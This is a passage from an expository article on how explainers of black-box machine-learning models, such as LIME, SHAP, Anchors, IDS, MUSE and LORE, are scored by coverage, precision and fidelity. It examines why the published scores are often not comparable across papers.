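# How LIME, SHAP, Anchors, decision sets and other rule-based explainers are scored, and whether the scores can be compared

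## The explanation methods and what their papers measured

A machine-learning model learns from past cases to make predictions about new ones, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan, whether a film review is favourable, or which disease a patient has. Many of the most accurate models are too big for anyone to follow. A neural network or a forest of a thousand decision trees does so much arithmetic for each prediction that reading through it would not tell a loan officer why the model predicted that an applicant would not repay. Researchers call such a model a black box, and they use the same term for a model that might be readable but is kept secret by its owner.

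An explainer is a method that explains the predictions of a black-box model. Many explainers need no access to the model's internals. They feed it inputs, record its predictions, and look for a simple pattern connecting the two, so they work on any model.

Papers that propose an explainer usually report scores as part of the argument that its explanations are good. Coverage, precision, fidelity and F1 recur across these papers. Whether the scores can be compared depends on what each paper computed and what kind of explanation it scored.

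### Local and global, weights and rules

A local explanation covers one prediction, and would answer an applicant who asks why the model refused her. A global explanation describes the model's overall behaviour, which is what a regulator would want. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) pointed out that a feature can matter a great deal to a model overall but hardly at all near a particular input, and vice versa, so having one kind of explanation doesn't automatically give you the other. Local explanations are easier to produce, since even a complicated model may behave simply near a single case, but the reader may not know how far from that case the explanation still holds.

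Explanations also take different forms, including feature weights and rules. A feature weight measures how much an input feature contributed to a prediction. In an example from the 2016 paper, a model predicts that a patient has flu; sneezing and headache count towards flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. A rule consists of one or more conditions, called predicates, joined by "and" and followed by a predicted class. An example is "if the words 'not' and 'bad' both occur in the review, predict a favourable review".

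Two years later, the same three researchers argued in *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) that weights mislead people because they don't show which inputs they apply to. The paper gives weight-based explanations of a sentiment model's predictions for two sentences. In one, "not" has a positive weight because it sits next to "bad". A reader who generalizes from this will expect "not" to have a positive effect in the other sentence too, but it doesn't. A rule applies only where all its predicates hold, so readers can tell which inputs it covers.

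An explanation's form affects how it can be scored as well as how it is read. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of weight-based explainers, treats Anchors as a boundary case because it outputs a rule without feature weights. We can measure what share of loan applicants a rule covers, but a list of weights has no ready equivalent. Testing whether the heaviest features are the ones the model really uses requires weights, so that test doesn't apply to a rule. To score both forms on one scale, Ribeiro and colleagues first had to invent a policy for how a reader would apply a list of weights to a new case. They tried more than one, and the scores changed depending on which they used.

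### What each method takes in and gives out

LIME, the method of the 2016 paper, takes a black box, one input, and a way of dividing the input into parts that a person would recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in a photograph. It switches off random subsets of the parts, runs the black box on each altered copy, and fits a linear model to the predictions, counting copies closer to the original more heavily. The linear model is a surrogate, meaning a simple model trained to imitate the black box, in this case only near one input. The output is a short list of parts with their weights in the linear model, and the list had ten entries in the paper's simulated experiments. The altered copies are drawn from a perturbation distribution, and every explainer that tests a model on artificial inputs has one. LIME also includes a procedure for choosing a few explanations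 that together give some picture of the whole model.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) based SHAP on the observation that LIME and five other methods all explain a prediction as the sum of a base value and one contribution per feature. They proved that only one such sum meets three conditions: the base value and contributions add up to the prediction, an absent feature contributes nothing, and a feature's contribution never falls when the model changes to rely on it at least as much as before. The contributions in this sum are Shapley values, from cooperative game theory. SHAP takes a black box, an input, and data for filling in features that it treats as unknown, and returns one weight per feature.

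Their paper illustrates the arithmetic with a toy sickness score, which is 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. To explain the score of a patient with both, the calculation starts from neither symptom and adds them one at a time. If fever is added first, it raises the score by 5, and cough then lowers it by 3. If cough is added first, it raises the score by 5, and fever then lowers it by 3. Averaged over both orders, each symptom gets a weight of 1, and the weights sum to the patient's score of 2.

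Anchors takes much the same inputs as LIME, plus a required level of precision, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 95 percent. It returns an anchor, a rule under which the black box almost always makes the same prediction as the one being explained. The search starts from an empty rule, which applies to everything, and adds predicates one at a time. At each step it samples artificial inputs that satisfy the candidate rules until it can identify the most precise ones. Among the rules that reach the required precision, it returns the one that applies most widely. On data from the loan website Lending Club, one anchor had a single predicate, under which a credit score of 649 or below meant a bad loan. Predictions near the model's decision boundary can need many more predicates. One anchor in the paper has nine and applies to hardly anyone except the person whose prediction it explains.

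Interpretable Decision Sets (IDS) is a rule-based model that predicts true outcomes itself, though it is often listed with methods that explain a black box. *Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) describes how it learns an unordered set of rules from a table of past cases with their true outcomes. One of its rules for medical records predicts lung cancer for smokers aged 50 or over with a respiratory illness. Each rule is meant to be read alone, unlike those in a decision list, which are joined by "else", so that the fifth rule applies only to people not covered by the first four. IDS predicts the most common class when no rule applies and uses a tie-break when rules disagree.

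*Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) introduces MUSE, which produces a global explanation of a black-box model as a two-level decision set. MUSE takes a dataset, the labels that the black box has assigned to it and, optionally, some features the user cares about. The outer conditions of the decision set pick out a subgroup, such as patients who smoke and do not exercise, and the inner rules describe how the black box labels people within it. In their experiments, the researchers capped the explanation at 20 rules and five subgroups.

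*Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) introduces LORE, which explains single predictions of a black box with two possible decisions. A genetic algorithm generates about a thousand artificial neighbours of the input, with a target of half getting the same decision as the input and half getting the opposite one. LORE then trains a small decision tree on these neighbours. The path that the input follows through the tree becomes the rule. The nearest paths to the opposite decision become counterfactual rules, which state what would have to change. In the paper's illustration, the black box refuses a loan of 10,000 to a 22-year-old without a job. The rule is that applicants who are 25 or under, have no job and want more than 5,000 are refused. Under one counterfactual rule, applicants over 25 who ask for 5,000 or less get the loan,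 and under another, applicants with a clerk's job and a car get it.

### Right about the model, or right about the world

Five of the methods describe what another model predicts, whereas IDS predicts what will happen, so what counts as a correct answer is different for IDS.

In an invented example, a lender has 100 loan applicants. Of the 100, its black box predicts repayment for 60, and 65 actually repay. An explainer produces the rule "if no past default and income over 40,000, then repayment", which covers 25 applicants. Of those 25, the black box predicts repayment for 24, and 20 actually repay.

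How often the rule is right depends on the reference label, the answer used to check it, which can be either the black box's prediction or the true outcome. The rule matches the black box's prediction for 24 of 25 applicants (96 percent), but it matches what the applicants did for only 20 of the same 25 (80 percent). If one counts these real applicants instead of artificial ones, the rule meets the 95 percent threshold for an anchor under the first label and falls well short under the second.

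Whether to score a rule against the black box's predictions or the true outcomes depends on what the rule is for. The black box predicts repayment for 24 of the 25 covered applicants, but only 20 repay, so it is wrong about at least four. A faithful explanation has to reproduce those errors. Scoring it against true outcomes would count them against it, and might favor a rule that describes a better model than the one the lender is using. If the lender wants to replace the black box with the rule when approving loans, the 80 percent who repay is the figure that matters, and agreement with the old model matters little.

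Scores published for the same method can be based on different labels. IDS, for example, has two sets of scores from overlapping groups of researchers. The 2016 scores measure how well it predicted what happened to real defendants, students and patients. In 2019, to compare MUSE with other methods, Lakkaraju and colleagues ran IDS and a decision-list learner on labels from a neural network, treating those labels as the ground truth. The resulting fidelity scores measure agreement with the network, so they should not be put in the same column as the 2016 scores, even though both are reported for IDS.

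Some measures use neither label, such as the number of rules in a decision set. One of LIME's tests instead compares an explanation with a known list of the features that a simple model uses, and one of SHAP's compares the weights with the credit people assign when they understand the function.

### The measures in the six papers

Coverage is the share of inputs to which a rule applies, and precision is the share of those inputs whose reference label matches the rule's class. Fidelity is how closely an explanation reproduces the black box's predictions. Recall is the share of a class's cases that a method finds, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Rule width, which many papers call rule length, is the number of predicates in a rule, and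 overlap is the extent to which several rules apply to the same inputs. A simulated user is a program that stands in for a person and applies an explanation by a fixed procedure.

The "adult" dataset contains census records and is used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. "Rcdv" contains records of released prisoners and is used to predict re-arrest. "Compas" contains records of defendants with risk scores, "german" contains records of a thousand bank customers with good or bad credit, and MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits.

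| Paper | Form of explanation | Measures reported | Datasets | Models explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues | Local; a short list of feature weights | Recall of the features a simple model uses; F1 of a simulated user's trust in predictions; simulated choice between two classifiers; tests with people | Book and DVD reviews; newsgroup posts and web pages on religion; wolf and husky photographs | Logistic regression, decision trees, nearest neighbours, support vector machines, random forests |
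| SHAP, Lundberg and Lee | Local; one weight per feature | Accuracy of the estimated weights for a given number of model queries; agreement with credit assigned by people; change in log-odds after masking pixels | Inputs to two decision trees; two short story problems; MNIST | Decision trees, two toy functions, a convolutional neural network |
| Anchors, Ribeiro and colleagues | Local; one rule | Precision and coverage, for simulated users and for people; time per prediction; preference poll | Adult, rcdv, lending; questions about two images | Logistic regression, boosted trees, a neural network, a system that answers questions about images |
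| IDS, Lakkaraju and colleagues | Global; a decision set that is itself the classifier | AUROC; overlap; share of cases uncovered; rule width; number of rules; share of classes with a rule; people's accuracy, time and word count | Bail, student and medical records | None |
| MUSE, Lakkaraju and colleagues | Global; a two-level decision set | Fidelity; number of rules; average predicates per rule; overlap; number of cases covered; people's accuracy and time; preference survey | Bail, student and depression records | A five-layer neural network in the printed results; also boosted trees, random forests, decision trees, support vector machines |
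| LORE, Guidotti and colleagues | Local; one rule plus counterfactual rules | Agreement with the black box in five versions (hit, fidelity, l-fidelity, cl-fidelity, c-hit); precision; coverage; stability over repeated runs; size of rule and tree | Adult, compas, german | Support vector machines, random forests, neural networks |

No measure appears in all six rows of the table. Tests with human subjects come closest, but the five papers that include them set quite different tasks, and the LORE paper leaves such a test for future work. The papers also share few datasets. Anchors and LORE both use the adult dataset. IDS and MUSE both use the bail and student records, though the bail records have four possible outcomes in one paper and two in the other. LIME and SHAP share no dataset with each other or with any other method in the table.

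Shared terms are not much help in comparing scores either. The same three people wrote the LIME and Anchors papers, but the two papers define "coverage" with unrelated formulas. In the LIME paper it is the total importance of the features that appear in a chosen set of explanations, while in the Anchors paper it is the fraction of inputs an explanation applies to.

The rule-based rows also call for caution because these methods were scored partly on properties they were designed to achieve. IDS chooses its rules by maximising a weighted sum of seven terms, which reward few rules, short rules, little overlap, a rule for every class, precision and recall. Lakkaraju and colleagues then compared it with older methods on number of rules, rule width, overlap and share of classes covered. Those scores are a fair check that the optimisation worked, but weaker evidence that IDS beats a method that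 wasn't designed to keep its rules short. Much the same applies to the precision of anchors, which the search already guarantees with high probability, and to MUSE, whose objective includes fidelity, overlap and the number of predicates.

### An audit of five explainers

*Investigation and Comparison of Evaluation Methods of Model-Agnostic Explainable AI Models* (Oedayrajsingh Varma, 2022), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, catalogues measures from the literature and checks which of them the papers for five explainers used. The catalogue has nine human-centred measures, which need people, and 20 automatic ones that work for any type of model. The five explainers are LIME, SHAP, Anchors, PASTLE and CASTLE. La Gatta and colleagues introduced the last two in 2021. PASTLE combines feature weights with reference points called pivots, while CASTLE combines feature weights with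 clusters of similar cases and a decision rule.

Together, the five papers used 3 of the 20 automatic measures and 6 of the 9 human-centred ones. The three automatic measures were fidelity, accuracy, and the level of agreement or disagreement between surrogate and black box. The most common human-centred measure was understanding, which four papers used. Only one measured trust, although trust is supposed to be one of the main reasons for explaining models. The thesis classed every task given to human subjects as a substitute for real use. The papers also used four measurements that are not in the thesis's catalogue, including computing speed and SHAP's comparison with human intuition.

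More useful than the totals is what the thesis shows about measures with the same label. It credits four papers with measuring fidelity, and they did so in four ways:

- LIME's paper counted how many of a simple model's known features the explanation recovered.
- SHAP's masked the pixels that an explanation marked as important and watched the prediction move.
- Anchors' had simulated users predict the model's output.
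- CASTLE's computed the coverage and precision of its rules on a test set.

Measures of understanding also differ between papers. Participants in the Anchors study predicted the model's output on new cases and could answer "I don't know", while those in the PASTLE study sorted five cases by how probable they thought a given class was. Oedayrajsingh Varma concluded that the field lacks standard methods and units of measurement, and this evidence supports that conclusion.

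The count of 3 in 20 depends on how the measures are classified. The thesis itself describes the level of disagreement as another measure of fidelity. The catalogue defines accuracy as the share of a surrogate's predictions that are correct, but credits it to the SHAP paper, which measures how close the estimated weights come to the exact ones. Without those two, only one automatic measure remains. On the other hand, the catalogue lists "representativeness", the number of cases an explanation covers, as unused, although Anchors and CASTLE both report coverage, which the thesis files under fidelity. The human-centred total is also unclear, because the summary table names only five measures. The sixth is presumably preference, from the poll in the Anchors study.

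The audit also leaves out IDS, MUSE and LORE, and the catalogue has no entry for the number of rules, their width or their overlap. To cover rule-based explainers properly, the audit would need to add these methods and measures.

Later reviews found the same inconsistency on a larger scale. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) reviewed eleven surveys of explanation measures published between 2021 and 2025. It reported that papers use the same metric name for different definitions, and different names for the same property. One of those surveys, by Pawlicki and colleagues, identified close to a hundred metrics. Another, by Dembinsky and colleagues, merged similar metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups.

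## Coverage and precision of a single rule

The invented loan rule, "if no past default and income over 40,000, then repayment", applies to 25 of the lender's 100 applicants, so its coverage is 25 percent. Its precision is 96 percent against the black box's predictions and 80 percent against the true outcomes.

Those figures are based on real applicants, but explainers usually count artificial ones, and that alone can change the coverage. Suppose that 50 of the 100 applicants have no past default and 40 earn over 40,000. An explainer that draws each feature independently will give both properties to 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 percent, of its artificial applicants. The real share is 25 percent because the two properties are correlated. Of the 50 applicants without a default, 25 earn over 40,000, compared with 15 of the 50 who have defaulted. So one paper could report 25 percent and another 20 percent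 for the same rule and black box.

### How Anchors defines and finds a rule

The Anchors paper defines both measures as probabilities over artificial inputs. Let f be the black box, x the input whose prediction needs explaining, and A a rule that holds for x. The perturbation distribution D supplies altered versions of x, each called z, and D(z | A) supplies only versions for which the rule holds. Then:

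precision(A) = probability that f(z) = f(x), with z drawn from D(z | A)

coverage(A) = probability that A holds for z, with z drawn from D

True outcomes appear in neither formula, so the loan rule's 80 percent is not a precision in this sense at all.

D depends on the kind of data. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues replaced words with random words of the same part of speech, favouring those with similar meanings. For images, they pasted another picture over everything outside the rule. For tables, they held the features in the rule fixed and took all the others from a single row of a validation dataset. This keeps the other features in realistic combinations with one another, though not always with the features in the rule. If the sampled row belonged to an applicant who has defaulted and earns 20,000, the sampler would overwrite those two entries and keep her age, job and debts. An anchor's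 precision is an average over such mixed rows, so it can't be calculated from the count of 24 in 25 real applicants.

Nobody can compute the precision exactly for an arbitrary black box, so the definition of an anchor asks for high precision with high probability:

P(precision(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here τ is the required precision of 0.95, and Ribeiro and colleagues set δ to 0.05. The number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of features, so the algorithm can't try them all. It searches as follows:

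1. It starts from the empty rule and makes candidates by adding one predicate that is true of x.
2. It estimates which candidates are most precise with a bandit algorithm, a method named after slot machines. Each candidate is a machine, and each pull is one artificial input that satisfies the candidate. The pull pays out if the black box keeps its original prediction. The algorithm keeps an upper and a lower bound on each candidate's precision and spends its pulls on the current leader and the rival with the highest upper bound. It stops when the rival's upper bound is no more than 0.1 above the leader's lower bound.
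3. It keeps the ten best candidates instead of only one. This is a beam search, and it protects against an early choice that looks good but leads nowhere.
4. It tests each survivor against the threshold, drawing more samples where the bounds still straddle 0.95, and remembers the anchor with the highest coverage so far.
5. It extends the survivors by another predicate and drops any whose coverage is already below that of the best anchor, since a further predicate can only lower coverage. When no candidates remain, it returns the best anchor.

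The search always ends, because a rule that fixes every feature of x is certain to preserve the prediction.

A clear advantage of artificial inputs is that the explainer can draw as many as it needs. A rule that matches on 24 of 25 inputs appears to meet a 95 percent precision threshold, but a rule with a true precision of only 82 percent would do at least that well about one time in twenty. If the true precision is 96 percent, confirming with confidence that it exceeds 95 percent takes on the order of a thousand samples or more, so a lender with 25 covered applicants could not confirm it from those applicants alone.

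### Three meanings in one paper

Coverage and precision originally described what people can do with an explanation, not how a rule performs on artificial inputs. *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced an early version of anchors called aLIME, defined coverage as how often people think they can predict the model's behaviour, and precision as how accurate those predictions are. It also defined a third property, effort, as the work of understanding or applying the explanation.

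An algorithm can't optimise what people think, so the paper used substitutes. It measured precision as the rule's expected accuracy on sampled inputs, and effort as the number of predicates. aLIME had no separate term for coverage and looked for the shortest rule that was precise enough, on the reasoning that longer rules cover less. Only the 2018 paper made coverage the quantity to maximise.

That paper still uses the older meaning as well, along with one in between:

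| Part of the Anchors paper | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Definition and search | Share of artificial inputs to which the rule applies | Share of artificial inputs satisfying the rule for which the black box keeps its prediction |
| Simulated users | Share of real test cases for which the program makes a prediction | Share of those predictions that match the black box |
| Tests with people | Share of test cases that people answer with anything but "I don't know" | Share of those answers that match the black box |

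The paper calls the human version of coverage "perceived", and it differs from the simulated version. On the adult census data, people who had seen one anchor answered 43 percent of the cases, while the simulated user's average coverage was never above 11 percent. The simulated user applies only the rule, whereas people also use whatever else they know, which in that study included ten predictions they had browsed beforehand.

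### Anchors and LIME with simulated users

The experiment with simulated users is the paper's main numerical comparison with LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a logistic regression, an ensemble of 400 boosted trees and a small neural network on each of three datasets: adult, rcdv (re-arrest of released prisoners) and lending. They produced an explanation for every case in a validation set, applied each explanation to the whole test set, and averaged the results.

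With an anchor, the simulated user predicts wherever the rule holds and abstains elsewhere. The researchers tried two policies for LIME's weights. A naive user applies the weights to every test case. A second user predicts only when LIME's linear model gives a probability above a threshold, which the researchers tuned separately for each dataset and model until LIME's average precision equalled that of anchors. All figures below are percentages.

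| Dataset | Model | Precision, anchors | Precision, naive LIME | Coverage, anchors | Coverage, tuned LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Logistic regression | 95.6 | 81.0 | 10.7 | 21.6 |
| Adult | Boosted trees | 96.2 | 81.0 | 9.7 | 20.2 |
| Adult | Neural network | 95.6 | 79.6 | 7.6 | 17.3 |
| Rcdv | Logistic regression | 95.8 | 76.6 | 6.8 | 17.3 |
| Rcdv | Boosted trees | 94.8 | 71.7 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
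| Rcdv | Neural network | 93.4 | 65.7 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Lending | Logistic regression | 99.7 | 80.2 | 28.6 | 12.2 |
| Lending | Boosted trees | 99.3 | 79.9 | 28.4 | 9.1 |
| Lending | Neural network | 96.7 | 77.0 | 16.6 | 5.4 |

Anchors have higher precision than LIME in every row, by 14 to 28 points, but the two are scored on different sets of cases. The naive user applies LIME to all the test cases, while the anchors apply to 1 to 29 percent of them. Any method would look more precise if it could leave out the other 71 to 99 percent.

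The coverage columns compare the methods at equal precision, and the results are mixed. Tuned LIME covers more in five of the nine rows, including all three for adult, where it covers about twice as much as anchors. Anchors cover two to three times as much on lending. Ribeiro and colleagues rightly saw no clear winner, but they also said that LIME could not outperform anchors even with thresholds no real user could find. That is true only of the table as a whole, since LIME did outperform anchors in five rows. They are right that a real user could not find the thresholds, which were tuned on the test set itself and ranged from 67 to 91 percent. A person reading a LIME explanation would have no way of knowing where to stop trusting it.

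Two of the anchor precisions, both on rcdv, are below the 95 percent that the search is supposed to guarantee. This is consistent with the guarantee, which applies to inputs drawn from the perturbation distribution, not to real test cases, and allows for some failures. But an average of 93.4 percent means that some individual anchors did worse than that on real prisoners. On lending, precision exceeds 99 percent for two models, presumably because predicates can only be added whole and a single one about credit score can almost determine the prediction.

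The 2016 paper shows how much the simulated user's policy matters. In it, Ribeiro and colleagues ran a similar comparison on the adult data, also with 400 boosted trees. They assumed that a LIME explanation covers every case within a certain distance of the original, and they varied the distance to trace a curve of precision against coverage. For aLIME, they traced the curve by varying the required precision. aLIME was more precise at every level of coverage. In 2018, with the same dataset and the same kind of model, LIME covered 20.2 percent and anchors 9.7 percent at equal precision. The search algorithm had changed by then, and the later models were trained on data with balanced classes. But the simulated LIME user had also switched from a distance cut-off to a probability cut-off, and the 2018 paper reports that distance cut-offs did strictly worse. A good part of LIME's weaker result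 in 2016 may therefore have come from the distance cut-off.

### Why precision needs coverage beside it

A rule can easily reach high precision by covering very few applicants. A rule that fixes every feature of one loan applicant covers 1 of the 100 applicants and matches the black box every time. The empty rule, "predict repayment for everyone", covers all 100 but matches the black box for only 60. The loan rule, with 25 percent coverage and 96 percent precision, is more useful than either, but it would rank below the one-person rule on precision alone and below the empty rule on coverage alone.

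Anchors sets its precision threshold in advance, so an average precision of 96 percent can't show that it is better than another method. If someone raised the threshold to 99 percent, precision would rise towards 99 percent and the rules would cover fewer cases. A fair comparison either fixes precision and compares coverage, as in the right-hand columns of the table, or plots the whole curve of precision against coverage, as the aLIME paper did.

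Adding a predicate can never raise a rule's coverage, and it can also lower its precision. Suppose a third predicate narrows the loan rule from 25 applicants to 10, and the one applicant for whom the black box predicts default is still among them. Precision drops from 96 to 90 percent, and coverage from 25 to 10 percent. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) point out in *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* that, for this reason, removing predicates one at a time until no single one can be removed may leave a rule that could still be smaller.

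Average coverage also depends on which predictions are explained. For boosted trees on rcdv, the average anchor covers 4.8 percent of the test cases. Ribeiro and colleagues also used a greedy procedure to choose a set of anchors that together cover the most validation cases, and ten of these covered about half of the test data. In the aLIME paper, the best two rules covered 65 percent of adult and 81 percent of a hospital dataset. These figures give the combined coverage of selected rules, so they can't be compared with an average over single rules.

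### Anchors for text, where the code minimises length

The official Anchors code for text differs somewhat from the method in the Anchors paper. In *A Sea of Words*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) analysed the code as of February 2023 and found two differences. First, by default the code looks for the shortest rule that reaches 95 percent precision, as aLIME did, and doesn't maximise coverage. Computing coverage can be slow, and it requires a collection of documents that the user may not have. Second, the code alters texts more crudely. It gives each word outside the candidate rule a one-half chance of being replaced with a meaningless token.

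Lopardo and colleagues define coverage for text as the share of documents in a collection that contain all the words of the anchor. In their example, the anchor for a restaurant review consists of the words "great", "not", "bad" and "fine", and has a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.12. The precision is measured on altered copies of that one review, while the coverage is measured on a collection of real reviews.

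The gap between those populations can badly mislead a reader, as one of their results shows. In their example, a classifier calls a review favourable only if it contains both "very" and "good", so the right explanation is the pair of words. For a review in which "good" occurs once and "very" occurs m times, the shorter rule "good" has a precision of 1 − (1/2)^m, because each "very" disappears with probability one half and the prediction changes only if all of them do. With four occurrences of "very", the precision is 93.75 percent, which is too low, so the anchor has to include "very". With five it is 96.9 percent, so the shorter rule passes and "very" drops out of the explanation. Lopardo and colleagues ran the official code 100 times on each version of such a review and saw this happen, with some random variation.

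The 96.9 percent figure is correct, but it applies only to perturbed copies of a review that contains "very" five times. Among those copies, "good" is nearly sufficient for the prediction. A person who reads the anchor as a rule about reviews in general will be wrong about every review that contains "good" without "very".

Minimising a rule's length also does not always maximise its coverage, because one unusual word can cover fewer documents than two common ones. Lopardo and colleagues proved, under some simplifying assumptions, that for a linear classifier the search adds words in order of their coefficient multiplied by their inverse document frequency, which is larger for rarer words. If two words have equal coefficients, the search adds the rarer one first. This helps precision, because the rarer word moves the classifier's score further, but it reduces coverage, because fewer documents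 contain that word.

They tested the predicted order on logistic models for three sets of reviews, measuring the overlap between the words in each anchor and the words the theory predicts (1 means identical sets). The overlap was 0.69 for restaurant reviews, 0.35 for Yelp and 0.32 for film reviews from IMDB. It rose to 0.82, 0.80 and 0.59 when they kept only reviews that the model classified with a probability below 0.75. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023), by the same researchers, explains that when the model is very confident, many different anchors satisfy the criteria, and the code picks one of them at random. Two runs on the same review can therefore give different words, both with a precision above 95 percent, and precision gives no basis for choosing between them.

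### A faster search and what it costs

The bandit sampling in Anchors can take thousands of queries per explanation, which requires a lot of compute when the black box is a language model. *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) reduces that compute by reusing rules from earlier explanations. While explaining one input, the method saves an intermediate rule with a precision of about 80 percent, which is still short and general. For a similar input, it retrieves that rule and replaces each predicate with the closest match in the new input. If the saved rule uses the word "best" and the new text contains "nice", the adapted rule uses "nice". The ordinary search then adds predicates until the rule reaches 95 percent precision.

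Yu and colleagues tested this on Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, classifying the sentiment of 2,100 short texts. The average time per explanation fell from 513 to 59 seconds, an 8.74-fold speedup, and the number of samples fell by 87 percent. For the other models in the main experiment, which classified tables, texts and images, the speedup was 1.69- to 2.11-fold.

Precision hardly changed, because the method keeps adding predicates until precision is high enough. Any harm from a poor starting rule would therefore show up in coverage or length. On Llama, average coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09 (about 10 percent) and average length rose from 4.34 to 5.39 predicates (about 24 percent). These changes are close to the limits of 10 and 25 percent that Yu and colleagues set when they tuned the method for speed. In a further test with a smaller language model, Gemma-2-2B, coverage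 on one sentiment dataset fell from 0.17 to 0.13, a loss of nearly a quarter, which Yu and colleagues call modest. On a news dataset, it fell from 0.50 to 0.48.

These figures are hard to compare with older ones because Yu and colleagues set δ to 0.6, which they describe as the default for Anchors, while the 2018 paper used 0.05. Under the definition of an anchor, which the MAnchors paper repeats, a δ of 0.6 requires a rule to reach the precision threshold with a probability of only 40 percent, compared with 95 percent in the original experiments. "Precision of at least 95 percent" is therefore a much weaker guarantee here than in 2018. The speedup is still a fair measurement, since both versions in the comparison used the same δ.

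### Checking precision by counting

Sampling gives an estimate of precision. For some black boxes it is possible to do better, by translating the model into logic and counting. In 2019, Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues, in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, did this for binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations can only be +1 or −1. They wrote the network and the anchor as logical formulas. A program then counted, to a close approximation, how many possible inputs satisfy the anchor and how many of those get the same prediction as the original case. The second count divided by the first is the precision. (The "models" in "model counting" are inputs that make a formula true, and have nothing to do with machine-learning models.)

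They trained one network on each of the adult, recidivism and lending datasets and computed anchors for 300 random test inputs per dataset. The precision reported by Anchors averaged over 0.99. Precision counted over the inputs each anchor covers was lower, on average by 0.34 for adult, 0.25 for recidivism and 0.13 for lending. An adult anchor with a reported precision of 99 percent would therefore typically hold for about 65 percent of the inputs it covers. When they counted only inputs that differ from the original in at most half of the features outside the anchor, the gaps narrowed to 0.20, 0.21 and 0.08.

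Narodytska and colleagues concluded that Anchors' precision estimates are unrealistically high for several datasets. However, they measured precision by counting, while Anchors estimates it by sampling, and the two methods measure different quantities.

The count gives every combination of feature values the same weight, including combinations that describe nobody, such as a female husband, whereas the Anchors sampler builds its inputs from rows of real data. A rule could hold for 99 percent of the sampler's inputs and 65 percent of all possible combinations, and both figures would be correct. The 2018 paper had warned that realistic perturbation distributions are hard to find for some kinds of data.

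In a companion study, *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) applied a much stricter test. They translated boosted trees into logic and counted an explanation as incorrect if even one possible input satisfied it but got a different prediction. By that standard, anchors failed in 80.5 percent of cases on the adult dataset, 99.4 percent on recidivism, 84.4 percent on compas and 99.7 percent on german, but only 3.0 percent on lending.

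These percentages are not error rates for Anchors' precision, because an anchor is meant to hold 95 percent of the time and a single counterexample doesn't refute it. Some counterexamples are still embarrassing. For a model that classifies animals, the anchor for a pit viper was that an animal without hair, milk, teeth or fins is a reptile. The toad, in the same dataset, meets all four conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian.

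LIME failed less often than Anchors on every dataset except lending. On adult, for example, it failed 61.3 percent of the time. But Ignatiev and colleagues had set the number of features LIME listed to match a rule they had already proved sufficient. On german, such rules averaged 9.0 features, compared with 2.2 for anchors. Explanations that fix more features allow fewer counterexamples, but they also cover fewer people.

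If the gap between reported and counted precision comes from the perturbation distribution, giving Anchors uniformly random data should close it. Izza and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the 2019 studies, tested this on decision trees, for which they could compute precision exactly. They ran Anchors once with the real training data and once with uniform samples, then scored both sets of rules over all feature combinations, weighted equally.

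| Dataset | Exact precision, real data (percent) | Exact precision, uniform samples (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 76.8 | 93.7 |
| Dermatology | 32.9 | 87.2 |
| Kr-vs-kp (chess endgames) | 69.4 | 97.3 |
| Soybean | 33.6 | 75.0 |
| Letter | 71.3 | 66.3 |
| Spambase | 63.3 | 65.3 |
| Texture | 32.2 | 31.6 |

Changing the distribution made a large difference on the first four datasets, and on adult it removed most of the shortfall from 95 percent. This supports the view that mismatched distributions caused much of the gap found in 2019. They can't explain all of it, because uniform samples barely helped or made the results slightly worse on letter, spambase and texture, and only the chess rules reached the threshold. Izza and colleagues add that the Anchors code can generate samples from outside the distribution the user supplies, and *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*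 (2022) repeats this. That may account for some of the remaining gap, but neither paper measures it separately.

The decision trees also showed that anchors can include features the model didn't use, which precision can't detect. A tree reaches each prediction along one path, so the features it used are the ones tested on that path. On the texture dataset, more than 80 percent of the features in the average anchor were not on the path, and on the adult dataset the figure was between 27 and 29 percent. A superfluous predicate may leave precision unchanged, but it would reduce coverage by making the rule apply to fewer inputs.

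Exact counting also shows how many extra features a rule needs to gain the last few percent of precision. For a naive Bayes classifier on the adult dataset, *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* reports that a rule with no exceptions needed 6.8 features on average. With a required precision of 95 percent and a target of at most four features, rules averaged 3.9 features and 96.9 percent precision.

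## Fidelity, or how often the explanation agrees with the model

Precision scores a rule only on the inputs it covers. Fidelity is a broader comparison, and it works for anything that can imitate a black box: a decision set, a tree, a linear model, or a single rule with a fallback answer. For an explanation g, a black box f and a set of inputs S, the simplest version is:

fidelity(g, S) = share of the inputs x in S for which g(x) = f(x)

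Replacing f(x) with the true outcome turns fidelity into accuracy. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) argues that researchers must assess the two separately.

The formula doesn't specify which inputs belong in S, or what g(x) is when no rule applies to x. Papers differ on both, and some use another score, such as F1, instead of the share.

### Agreement over a whole dataset

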